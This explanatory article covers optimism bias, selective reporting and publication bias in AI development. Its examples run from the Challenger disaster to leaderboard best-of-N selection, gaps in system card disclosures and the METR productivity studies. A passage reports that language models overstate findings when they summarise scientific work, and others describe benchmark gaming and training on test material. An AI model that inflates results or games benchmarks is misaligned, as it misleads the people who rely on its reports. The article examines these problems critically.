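# Optimism Bias and Failure Analysis in AI Development

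## What are optimism bias and failure analysis?

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes for oneself or one's own work than the evidence warrants. Failure analysis is the study of how a machine, a procedure or an organisation can go wrong. Engineers have long done it after accidents, but doing it beforehand can prevent some of them. Both apply when people judge the safety of something they built themselves, as developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do before each release. Most of the ideas are older than modern AI, and an accident in spaceflight illustrates them.

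In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000, which would mean launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose one.

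Managers and engineers were less clearly divided than those two figures suggest. For the main engines alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100, and engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engines, at 1 in 10,000. Management again claimed 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne's estimate was therefore closer in ratio to that of NASA's management than to that of its engineers.

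The record of earlier rockets gave little support to the managers' view. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature designs, built with special care, might fail less than once in 100 flights, but probably not as rarely as once in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a vehicle with a crew "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

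Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on earlier flights hot gas had eroded some of them. The design did not allow for any erosion, but reviewers took the success of those flights as evidence that the next one would succeed too. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a test ring had failed only after being cut one full radius deep. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor.

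### Four biases

The classic measurement of optimism bias is Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. The good events included living past 80 and owning a home, and the bad ones included having a heart attack before 40 (Kruger and Burrus, *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*). But Kruger and Burrus found that their own students were too pessimistic about rare good events, and in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), Harris, de Molière and colleagues attribute results like Weinstein's to statistical artefacts.

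Weinstein's students compared themselves with other people, but optimism can also be measured against an objective standard. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* gives the example of someone who overestimates the chance of winning a lottery when the real odds are known. NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 can also be judged this way, because a count of failed rockets existed. So can any forecast by an AI developer that can be checked once the system is in use.

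The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. Those who finished within the study period had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of all the students met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. Students who predicted longer times did take longer, so the estimates were informative even though they were too early.

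Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, attributed the error to planners taking an internal approach, in which they think through the steps of the project at hand. Each possible setback looks unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs can be high. If a building project faces ten independent setbacks, each with a 5 per cent chance, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. An external approach starts from how long similar projects usually take. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalised for it, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole explanation.

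Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and remember evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone who is sure that chocolate gives her headaches remembers the headaches that followed chocolate but not the days when she ate it and felt fine. The reviewers who took eroded O-rings as evidence of a safety margin made a similar mistake.

Publication bias is the tendency for favourable or striking results to be published more often than dull or disappointing ones. Unlike the other three, it can exist without any one person having it. Published results can all be genuine and still mislead as a group, just as a family's holiday album can give the impression that it never rained even though every photograph is real.

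### Three claims that people run together

Critics often claim that AI developers expect too much of their systems, report results selectively, and do not search for failures. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

Suppose a company's engineers know that their customer-service chatbot invents a refund policy in one conversation out of fifty, but the company announces the product with only its average satisfaction score. This is selective reporting, which means publishing favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones, whatever the motive. The company tested carefully enough to count the failures, and nobody there is mistaken about how well the chatbot works. A rival firm might believe that its chatbot never invents policies, test it severely because a customer's contract requires it, and publish every failure. That firm was too optimistic, but it searched for failures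 properly and reported what it found.

Researchers can also fail to look for problems without being overly optimistic about their work or hiding results. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities, nine of them working mainly in AI or related areas, about the unintended consequences of their inventions. The researchers generally thought the subject was important but rarely did anything about it. They had no formal process for it, and academic life rewarded fast progress and publications. The sample was small and limited to universities, and the evidence is self-reported, so the study shows that the pattern exists but gives little evidence of how common it is in companies.

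Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers believed their own figure. He wrote that they may have wanted to assure the government of success in order to secure funds, or they may have sincerely believed the number, in which case they had communicated very little with their engineers. Buehler and colleagues make the same distinction. Promoters of large public works may deliberately give optimistic estimates to win political approval, while students finishing a thesis have no such reason and still underestimate how long the work will take.

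NASA also shows that a careful search for errors can survive among overconfident people. Its managers believed, or claimed to believe, that the shuttle's chance of failure was 1 in 100,000. But an independent group checking the flight software treated the programmers as adversaries and tested each release as a customer would. The group regarded any error found at that stage as very serious and traced its origin. Feynman judged this work to be of the highest quality.

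Optimism bias and selective reporting require different remedies and different evidence. A rule requiring companies to publish all their test results would address selective reporting, but it could not reveal failures that nobody looked for. Showing optimism bias requires developers' forecasts and the actual outcomes, while showing selective reporting requires a record of the tests they ran as well as the ones they published.

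### Loss, hazard, failure mode and misuse

Safety engineers use a few words more strictly than people do in everyday speech. Suppose a medical clinic has an AI assistant that answers patients' messages. The assistant contains a language model (a program that generates text) and can search patient records and send replies.

A loss is an outcome that the people affected consider unacceptable, such as a stranger reading a patient's diagnosis. (This is different from "loss" in machine learning, which is a number that measures a model's errors during training.) A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. For example, the clinic has a hazard if the assistant has drafted a reply to one patient that contains another patient's record. A nurse who reads the draft can still stop it, but if nobody reads it because the day is busy, the reply goes out and the loss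 occurs.

A failure mode is a specific way that a component, a step or a whole system can fail to do what it should. In the clinic, the search might return the wrong patient when two share a name. Misuse is deliberate use of a system to cause harm, as when a violent ex-husband writes to it pretending to be his ex-wife and asks when her next appointment is.

A loss can occur even when every part of a system works as designed and nobody misuses it. For example, the search may find the right record, the model may summarise it correctly, and the assistant may send it to the address on file, which is a mailbox that the whole family reads. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an American expert committee, points to a road-vehicle standard that covers such cases, in which a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities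 or a foreseeable misuse. The committee defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It treats safety as a matter of degree, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. The risk that remains after safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and somebody has to accept or refuse it.

### Why the model alone is not enough

Testing only the language model would have missed most of the clinic's problems, because a family shared a mailbox, a search tool returned the wrong record, and the nurse's attention depended on staffing. Even with the same model, a clinic where a nurse checks every message has a different risk from one where nobody does. Failure analysis should therefore cover the whole AI system, which includes the model, its tools, data, interface, safeguards, users and operators. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*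 (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) also includes society at large, since the model, its operating environment and society depend on one another.

The National Academies committee notes that a 5 per cent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, while conventional safety engineering requires critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. The two rates are not directly comparable, because misreading a picture does not necessarily make a subsystem fail. Still, the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. It concludes that designers must build systems that act safely even when their perception is uncertain, which would mean that much of the safety has to come from outside the model.

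Feynman praised the way NASA checked the space shuttle's software, but NASA took less care with the sensors that fed data to the computers. Anyone who examined only the software would have been falsely reassured. Certain temperature sensors sometimes failed, and NASA was still using them 18 months after the problem was discovered. It eventually had to call off a launch when two failed at once.

### Unintended is not the same as unforeseeable

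When a system does harm, its developer often calls the harm an unintended consequence. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 of "unanticipated consequences", and Do and colleagues explain that replacing "unanticipated" with "unintended" obscures whether anyone expected the harm. An unanticipated consequence is always unintended, since nobody can intend what they do not expect, but people can expect a consequence without intending it. For example, a company may release an assistant fully expecting that some patients' messages will reach the wrong reader, even though it does not want that to happen.

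Do and colleagues also include a case between these two in their definition, which is harm that the developers did not foresee but could have. The clinic's receptionist probably knows which families share a mailbox. If nobody asked her, the developers can truthfully say that they neither intended nor anticipated the loss, even though they could have prevented it. Do and colleagues cite Parvin and Pollock's argument that the phrase "unintended consequences" lets people disclaim responsibility for perfectly foreseeable outcomes. Failure analysis makes that defence harder because it requires someone to ask the receptionist before release and record her answer.

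### The tests and the discipline

AI developers often use three terms when they describe how they examine their systems. A benchmark, such as ImageNet, is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully. A system card is a developer's public report on a model's capabilities, tests, safeguards and known limits.

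Hazard analysis comes from safety engineering, which, according to Rismani and colleagues, took shape around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws and from human factors. It spread to fields such as aerospace, nuclear power and medical devices. Two of its methods come up often in work on AI. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each function can fail. In the newer system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for unsafe commands and missing feedback among people and machines. Commercial flying is a leading example of the profession's success. The National Academies committee calculates that, at the fatality risk of 2022, a person could take a jet every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Rismani and colleagues also list the Space Shuttle among the projects that used FMEA,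 but the Shuttle's flight reviews still grew laxer. The committee found minimal contact between machine learning researchers and safety engineers, and judged that the researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks.

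## How strongly do published AI results lean towards the favourable?

One way to measure publication bias is to count how many papers report positive results, meaning results that support the hypothesis tested. Daniele Fanelli did this for more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, published between 1990 and 2007. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026), the positive share rose above 80 per cent after 1999 and peaked at 88.6 per cent in 2005. In psychology, the share falls from 96 to 44 per cent when journals promise to publish a study whatever it finds. Scientists could get a high share by choosing their hypotheses well, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

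Fanelli's count stops well before the current wave of AI research. The most detailed evidence for machine learning comes from two reviews of narrow fields, in which the reviewers checked the claims as well as counting them.

### Papers that claim machine learning works better

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines attempts to solve partial differential equations faster. These equations describe how fluids flow, among many other things. Standard software can solve them accurately but slowly, and many researchers hope that neural networks could do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article that applied machine learning to a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 they found that were available by April 2023, 76 (93 per cent) claimed to beat the standard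 method, four reported doing worse, and two had similar or mixed results.

They then checked whether the 76 winning comparisons were fair. Their first rule was that the two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver also runs faster when it can be less accurate, so timing a rough answer from a neural network against a precise answer from a standard solver proves little. Their second rule was that the standard method must be efficient for the equation being solved. Sixty of the 76 articles (79 per cent) broke at least one rule, two more may have done so, and 14 passed. The articles that passed tended to report smaller gains.

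McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons against stronger standard methods, and the standard methods won seven. One neural network that had been reported as 1,000 times faster was 10 times slower than the stronger method. In another comparison, a reported speed-up of 1,000 times fell to 7. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited articles, so they are not a random sample, but they are the ones other researchers were most likely to rely on.

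Researchers can also leave out bad results. To check for this, McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that experts know is slower than standard methods at this task. Only 7 of the 60 mentioned how the technique compared in speed or computing needs, 5 of them in the abstract. By comparison, of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard methods, 61 said so in the abstract.

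The contrast between 8 per cent and 80 per cent is less informative because an article had to compare speeds somewhere to be among the 76, but not to be among the 60. The more useful figure is that 53 of the 60 articles did not mention a known weakness. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that they have evidence of biased reporting but no proof, and that their findings may not hold outside fluid-related problems.

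Kapoor and Narayanan (2021), in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, examined research on predicting civil wars. They found 15 recent papers that tested their predictions on separate data, and read the code of the 12 that came with complete code and data. Four had serious errors, and these were the only four claiming that newer machine-learning methods beat logistic regression, a much older statistical technique. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the newer methods were not substantially better.

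All four errors were forms of data leakage, in which a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. In one paper, more than 95 per cent of the values in the test data were missing. The authors filled the gaps using the training data and the outcomes the model was supposed to predict, so the test was no longer independent. Two other papers had the same problem because they reused a dataset that the same team had filled in. The fourth paper's model used variables that recorded civil wars in other datasets, which made civil wars easy to predict.

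If four errors had fallen at random on twelve papers, the chance that they would hit exactly those four would be 1 in 495. That figure overstates how unlikely the pattern is, because two papers inherited their errors and so the four were not independent. Leakage makes a model look better than it is, so papers with leakage are likely to be the ones that report impressive results. This can explain the pattern without coincidence or dishonesty. None of the errors was visible in the papers' text, so peer reviewers who did not read the code could not have caught them.

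Kapoor and Narayanan also list reviews from eight other fields. The reviews found pitfalls in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, 21 of 24 in one area of medicine and all 62 in radiology. The reviewers looked for different things and chose their papers in different ways, so averaging the rates would mean little.

Both reviews are somewhat old, and both concern machine learning as a tool for other sciences. Lee still relied on McGreivy and Hakim's count in April 2026. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a more recent review, a 2025 survey of 445 language-model benchmarks, which examined the tests instead of the results. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the ability they were supposed to measure, or no definition at all. A developer can honestly report a score on such a benchmark and still give readers the wrong idea of what the model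 can do.

### How often papers discuss harm

Researchers can also make their work look better by not mentioning the damage it could do. Abeba Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), analyses the values that 100 machine-learning papers appealed to. Performance came up in 87 of them. One paper discussed possible negative impacts, another mentioned that there might be some, and the other 98 did neither. Of the 100 papers, 71 did not mention any social need, and only 3 made a rigorous case that their research would meet one.

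Authors discuss negative effects more often when they have a section set aside for the subject. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) covers 91 papers on adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend models. Of these, 88 included a statement of broader impact. Forty-five of the statements discussed negative effects on society, and 22 discussed the limitations of the work. These figures are much higher than Birhane's, but the papers were about attacks, so possible harms were easy to identify. Even so, about half of the statements left out negative effects.

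NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, now asks authors in a checklist whether their paper discusses both the positive and the negative effects the work could have on society. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces the question. Authors may answer "no" or "not applicable" if they explain why. The conference expects many papers to be foundational research, but it asks authors to point out any direct path to a harmful use. A count of completed checklists would show how many authors engage with the question, but not whether they thought about it before they did the research.

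### Private tests and the best of ten

Companies often cite a leaderboard position when they announce a new AI model. One of the most influential leaderboards has been Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 by Google, and none by academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they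 began the study because their own model seemed to get fewer votes than its rivals.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions of a model are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten versions, each with a true score of 70, on a test with a standard error of 2 points (the typical size of its random error). Any one version has about a 6.7 per cent chance of scoring above 73, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50 per cent. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard errors, or 3.1 points, above the true value. The company would announce a score of about 73 for a model whose true score is 70, without falsifying anything.

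With 2 versions the average excess is 1.1 points, and with 27 it is 4.0. These figures assume the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If all the versions answer the same questions, their errors will be partly correlated and the excess will be smaller. The company can remove the excess by retesting the winning version on new questions and publishing only the second score.

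Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one of their models without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. If those are the usual 95 per cent margins, picking the best of 27 identical copies would raise the score by a little over 20 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

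These experiments do not show how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of its private versions. Meta's versions presumably also differed in quality, in which case some of the advantage of picking the best one was real. The paper's simulation allows for such differences, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

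The Llama 4 case also raised the question of whether the leaderboard model was the one people could use. Singh and colleagues say the site did not guarantee this, citing a statement from the site and press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models in the family. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. They call this an admission of manipulation. The remark is damaging coming from someone so senior, but it is short and does not establish which results were affected or by how much.

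Branford and Kraft also criticise OpenAI for funding FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it used to promote its o3 model, and for keeping the funding secret until it announced o3. The benchmark's makers, Epoch AI, had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Readers had good reason to want to know this, but it does not show that o3's score was inflated.

### What companies disclosed about dangerous abilities

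A high score makes the developer look good on most benchmarks, but on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the reassuring result is a low score or one no higher than the previous model's. A reader therefore needs to know how hard the test was and how well human experts do on it.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist McCaslin helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. For the best-documented test in each card, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in all three cards. No card included an example question, full details of how the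 testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, or a concrete statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

One omission made a model look less capable than it was. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggested that o3 was no more dangerous in this respect. But OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers used their harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The makers published their recommended method only after o3's release, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier version might hide a difference, as it warned them about another test whose format it had changed.

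Google's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts because they took the harder version of the virology test.

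Reed and colleagues do not accuse the companies of hiding bad news, and the gaps did not all favour the same side. For example, only Google's card gave labelled margins of error for the virology test. The companies wrote all three cards before STREAM existed. Typical disclosure at the time was probably worse, because Reed and colleagues picked these cards for being among the most detailed available, and some other companies had released no report for their main model or one with too little information to assess.

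### Evidence against widespread benchmark gaming

If developers routinely tuned their models to well-known benchmarks, or publicised only the benchmarks on which their models did well, the models should look better on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and found no statistically significant difference.

They began with a way of putting many benchmarks on one scale. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* that reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

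score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

They then labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine with the label and ten without. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. On average, the estimates were 0.12 units higher on the labelled benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier. They tested whether chance could explain this gap by repeatedly splitting the benchmarks into two groups at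 random. The random splits often produced gaps as large as the real one, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark anchored the scale.

This is useful evidence that published scores are not mostly a product of gaming. If developers' favourite benchmarks had exaggerated progress by a year or two, the test would probably have detected it. But with only 19 benchmarks, it could easily have missed a smaller effect, and the difference it found was in the direction gaming would produce.

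The label is also crude, because one developer's report puts a benchmark in the first group for everyone. A company that hides its poor score on a benchmark its rivals publicise would therefore go unnoticed. Some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own testing, where developers could not pick their best result. Ho and colleagues also focused on models not heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, which was sensible for measuring general capability but may have removed some of the worst cases. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work and employs two of the authors.

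Chatbot Arena was not among the benchmarks, so the result does not contradict Singh and colleagues. They found that training a model on data from the site raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Developers could therefore gain a lot on one leaderboard without much effect on an average over many benchmarks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They say researchers have documented test material from widely used benchmarks in models' training data, and they recommend keeping some tests secret and regularly replacing others. Language models drafted most of that report, although people checked it.

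The evidence is strongest for particular cases and fields. Anyone who uses a published score to choose a model should probably worry more about how the developer selected that score than about a general conspiracy to inflate scores.

### Whether AI systems inherit the bias

Researchers increasingly use AI systems to search the literature, summarise it and suggest experiments. Like a human reader, a system that relies on published papers cannot find a failed experiment that nobody wrote up. It is harder to tell whether AI systems make this problem worse.

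Lee argues that language models inherit the positive slant of the papers they learn from. The abstract presents this as a fact, but the body treats it as a hypothesis and proposes a test. Researchers would give several models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, ask for the probability that each succeeded, and compare the answers with the actual outcomes. If Lee is right, the models will be too confident about the trials that failed. Lee also cites a study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions. This suggests that failures contain useful information, but it does not show how biased a model becomes without them.

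Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to estimate the size of the effect, starting with the gap between how often papers present a hypothesis as successful and how often findings replicate. In psychology, if those rates are about 92 and 36 per cent, the gap is 56 percentage points. Chauhan then supposes that an AI system favours positive evidence by a factor of 1.4 when it searches, 1.3 when it writes and 1.2 when it evaluates, which multiply to about 2.18. Chauhan chose these factors with other studies in mind but did not measure them in any working system, so the total is an illustration of how small biases could compound, not an empirical finding.

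A 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee, cited by Chauhan, provides direct evidence about summaries. Language models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of their summaries of scientific work, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to broaden the original claims. For example, a summary might report that a drug helps patients when the trial included only young men. This differs from inheriting publication bias, since a model could overstate the findings of a perfectly balanced literature. But the two faults would compound if a model overstated papers that were already too favourable.

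AI systems may also help to decide what gets published. Lee reports that Pangram Labs' detection software flagged 21 per cent of the 75,800 peer reviews at ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. It is unknown whether such reviewers are worse than people at spotting an implausibly good result. Lee proposes to find out by comparing AI reviews written with and without access to records of failed research.

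## Why do developers emphasise favourable results?

Developers may honestly misjudge their own work, or their careers may depend on publishing successes. Their employers may hold back findings that hurt the business. Many developers may also lack a method for finding failures they would otherwise report. A favourable product announcement usually fits all of these explanations, so announcements alone can't show which is right.

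Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish the possible explanations. If developers honestly misjudge their work, their forecasts should be too favourable even in private, and even when they are paid for accuracy. If journals and career pressures filter out failures, the share of positive results should drop when journals accept studies before anyone knows the results. If company interests shape reporting, published versions should differ from researchers' drafts in ways that favour the company. If developers mainly lack a method for finding failures, giving them one and time to use it should reveal failures they had missed, even if their incentives stay the same.

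### How well programmers judge their own speed

The best test of individual judgement comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

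The developers in the study forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per cent. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so AI may have slowed them only slightly, but even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from the 20 per cent saving they believed they had made.

The programmers had no AI product to sell, and METR paid them $150 an hour, so company interests are unlikely to explain their mistake. Pride in their own work doesn't explain it well either, because outsiders made a bigger mistake. Machine-learning experts forecast a 38 per cent time saving and economists 39 per cent, although METR offered each of them up to $50 for accuracy and paid only about $20 for a forecast of 38 per cent.

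Earlier research may have misled the experts. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI cut the time for artificial coding tasks by 21 and 56 per cent. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles a lot of the text AI models learn from. If the experts relied on results like these, their error came partly from other researchers' choice of tasks.

The programmers' own experience didn't correct their estimates, perhaps because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and couldn't compare the two. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". One participant's account, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, supports that view. It describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing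 without AI, so the measured slowdown may not hold for those tasks. But the programmers also misjudged how AI affected their speed on the tasks they did submit, which the missing tasks can't explain.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero.

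METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up more by early 2026, but it can't say by how much. The experiment can't show whether the people who refused to work without AI were right about its value or were repeating the mistake of 2025, because they didn't take part.

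In a separate survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for a project that doesn't need one. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be representative.

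METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It was confident that the two whose public work it could see had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates because of it, although they may have overcorrected or do different work. If METR is right, telling people about their past errors makes their estimates more accurate, even if their incentives stay the same.

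AI companies rely on similar self-reports. According to METR, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 included surveys of fewer than 20 people, and the card for Mythos, a later model, reported a poll of 130. Companies use these surveys to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, which many of them treat as a danger sign. Inflated answers would therefore make a model look both more useful and more dangerous.

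### Whether optimism bias is partly an artefact

Psychologists disagree about how much of the classic evidence for optimism bias shows a real bias. Weinstein's students, on average, rated themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes. In a 2011 critique, Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that most people can be safer than average, so such ratings don't necessarily show bias.

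Suppose that 5 students in 100 will get a certain disease, and that all 100 know who will get it. A psychologist asks them to compare their own risk with the average student's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Ninety-five answer −3 and five answer +3, for an average of −2.7. The group looks very overoptimistic, though every answer is correct. Real students know far less about their futures, which shrinks the effect, but someone whose family has no history of the disease still has good reason to answer below zero.

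Harris and Hahn also pointed out that people tend to overestimate small risks, especially for others, whom they know less about. If the true risk is 5 per cent, a student might guess 12 per cent for herself and 20 per cent for her classmates. She would count as an optimist in Weinstein's comparison even though she overestimated both risks.

The same arithmetic should make people look pessimistic about rare good events, because most people rightly expect to miss out on them. Kruger and Burrus's findings fit this explanation better than they fit a general tendency to expect good things.

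Weinstein and three colleagues replied in 2013 that the criticism applies mainly when researchers average a group's comparisons with its peers, and is much weaker when they compare people's forecasts with what later happened to them. In response, Harris, de Molière and colleagues reported studies in 2017 that were designed to avoid the artefacts, and found no evidence that people's wishes biased their estimates.

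The dispute matters less for AI developers. The predictions of the students who handed in their theses late and of METR's programmers were checked against the actual times, so the artefacts Harris and Hahn describe can't explain their errors. But the critics may still be right that wishful thinking has little to do with these errors. METR's outside experts had nothing to gain from the programmers speeding up, and their predictions were further off than the programmers' own.

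Experts also err in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of AI experts and skilled forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is consistent with METR's result, because a person can underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and still overestimate how much a high score helps at work. Benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained problems, while METR's programmers worked on mature projects that had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code.

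Underestimating a model's abilities can also be complacent. A developer who expects the next model to be weak at biology will worry too little about whether it could help someone make a weapon. Calling developers "optimistic" therefore means little unless it is clear what they were forecasting.

### What happens when journals accept a study in advance

Publication bias is a separate problem from biased judgement, and a comparison from psychology helps to isolate it. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 152 randomly chosen ordinary studies with the first in each of 71 Registered Reports, which journals accept on the question and the method, before anyone knows the results. The result was positive in 96 per cent of the ordinary studies and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

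A little algebra shows how severe the filter would have to be to produce that difference by itself. Suppose that a share *p* of all studies come out positive, that every positive study gets published, and that a share *q* of the negative ones do. The positive share of the published literature is then

*p* / (*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 0.44, the result reaches 0.96 only when *q* is about 0.03, which means psychologists would have to publish only about one negative result in 30.

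Some of that filtering happens before an editor sees anything. Lee cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of null results. If researchers published all the rest, *q* would be one-third and about 70 per cent of published results would be positive. For that share to reach 96 per cent, journals would also have to reject about nine in ten of the negative papers researchers wrote, or something else would have to explain the gap.

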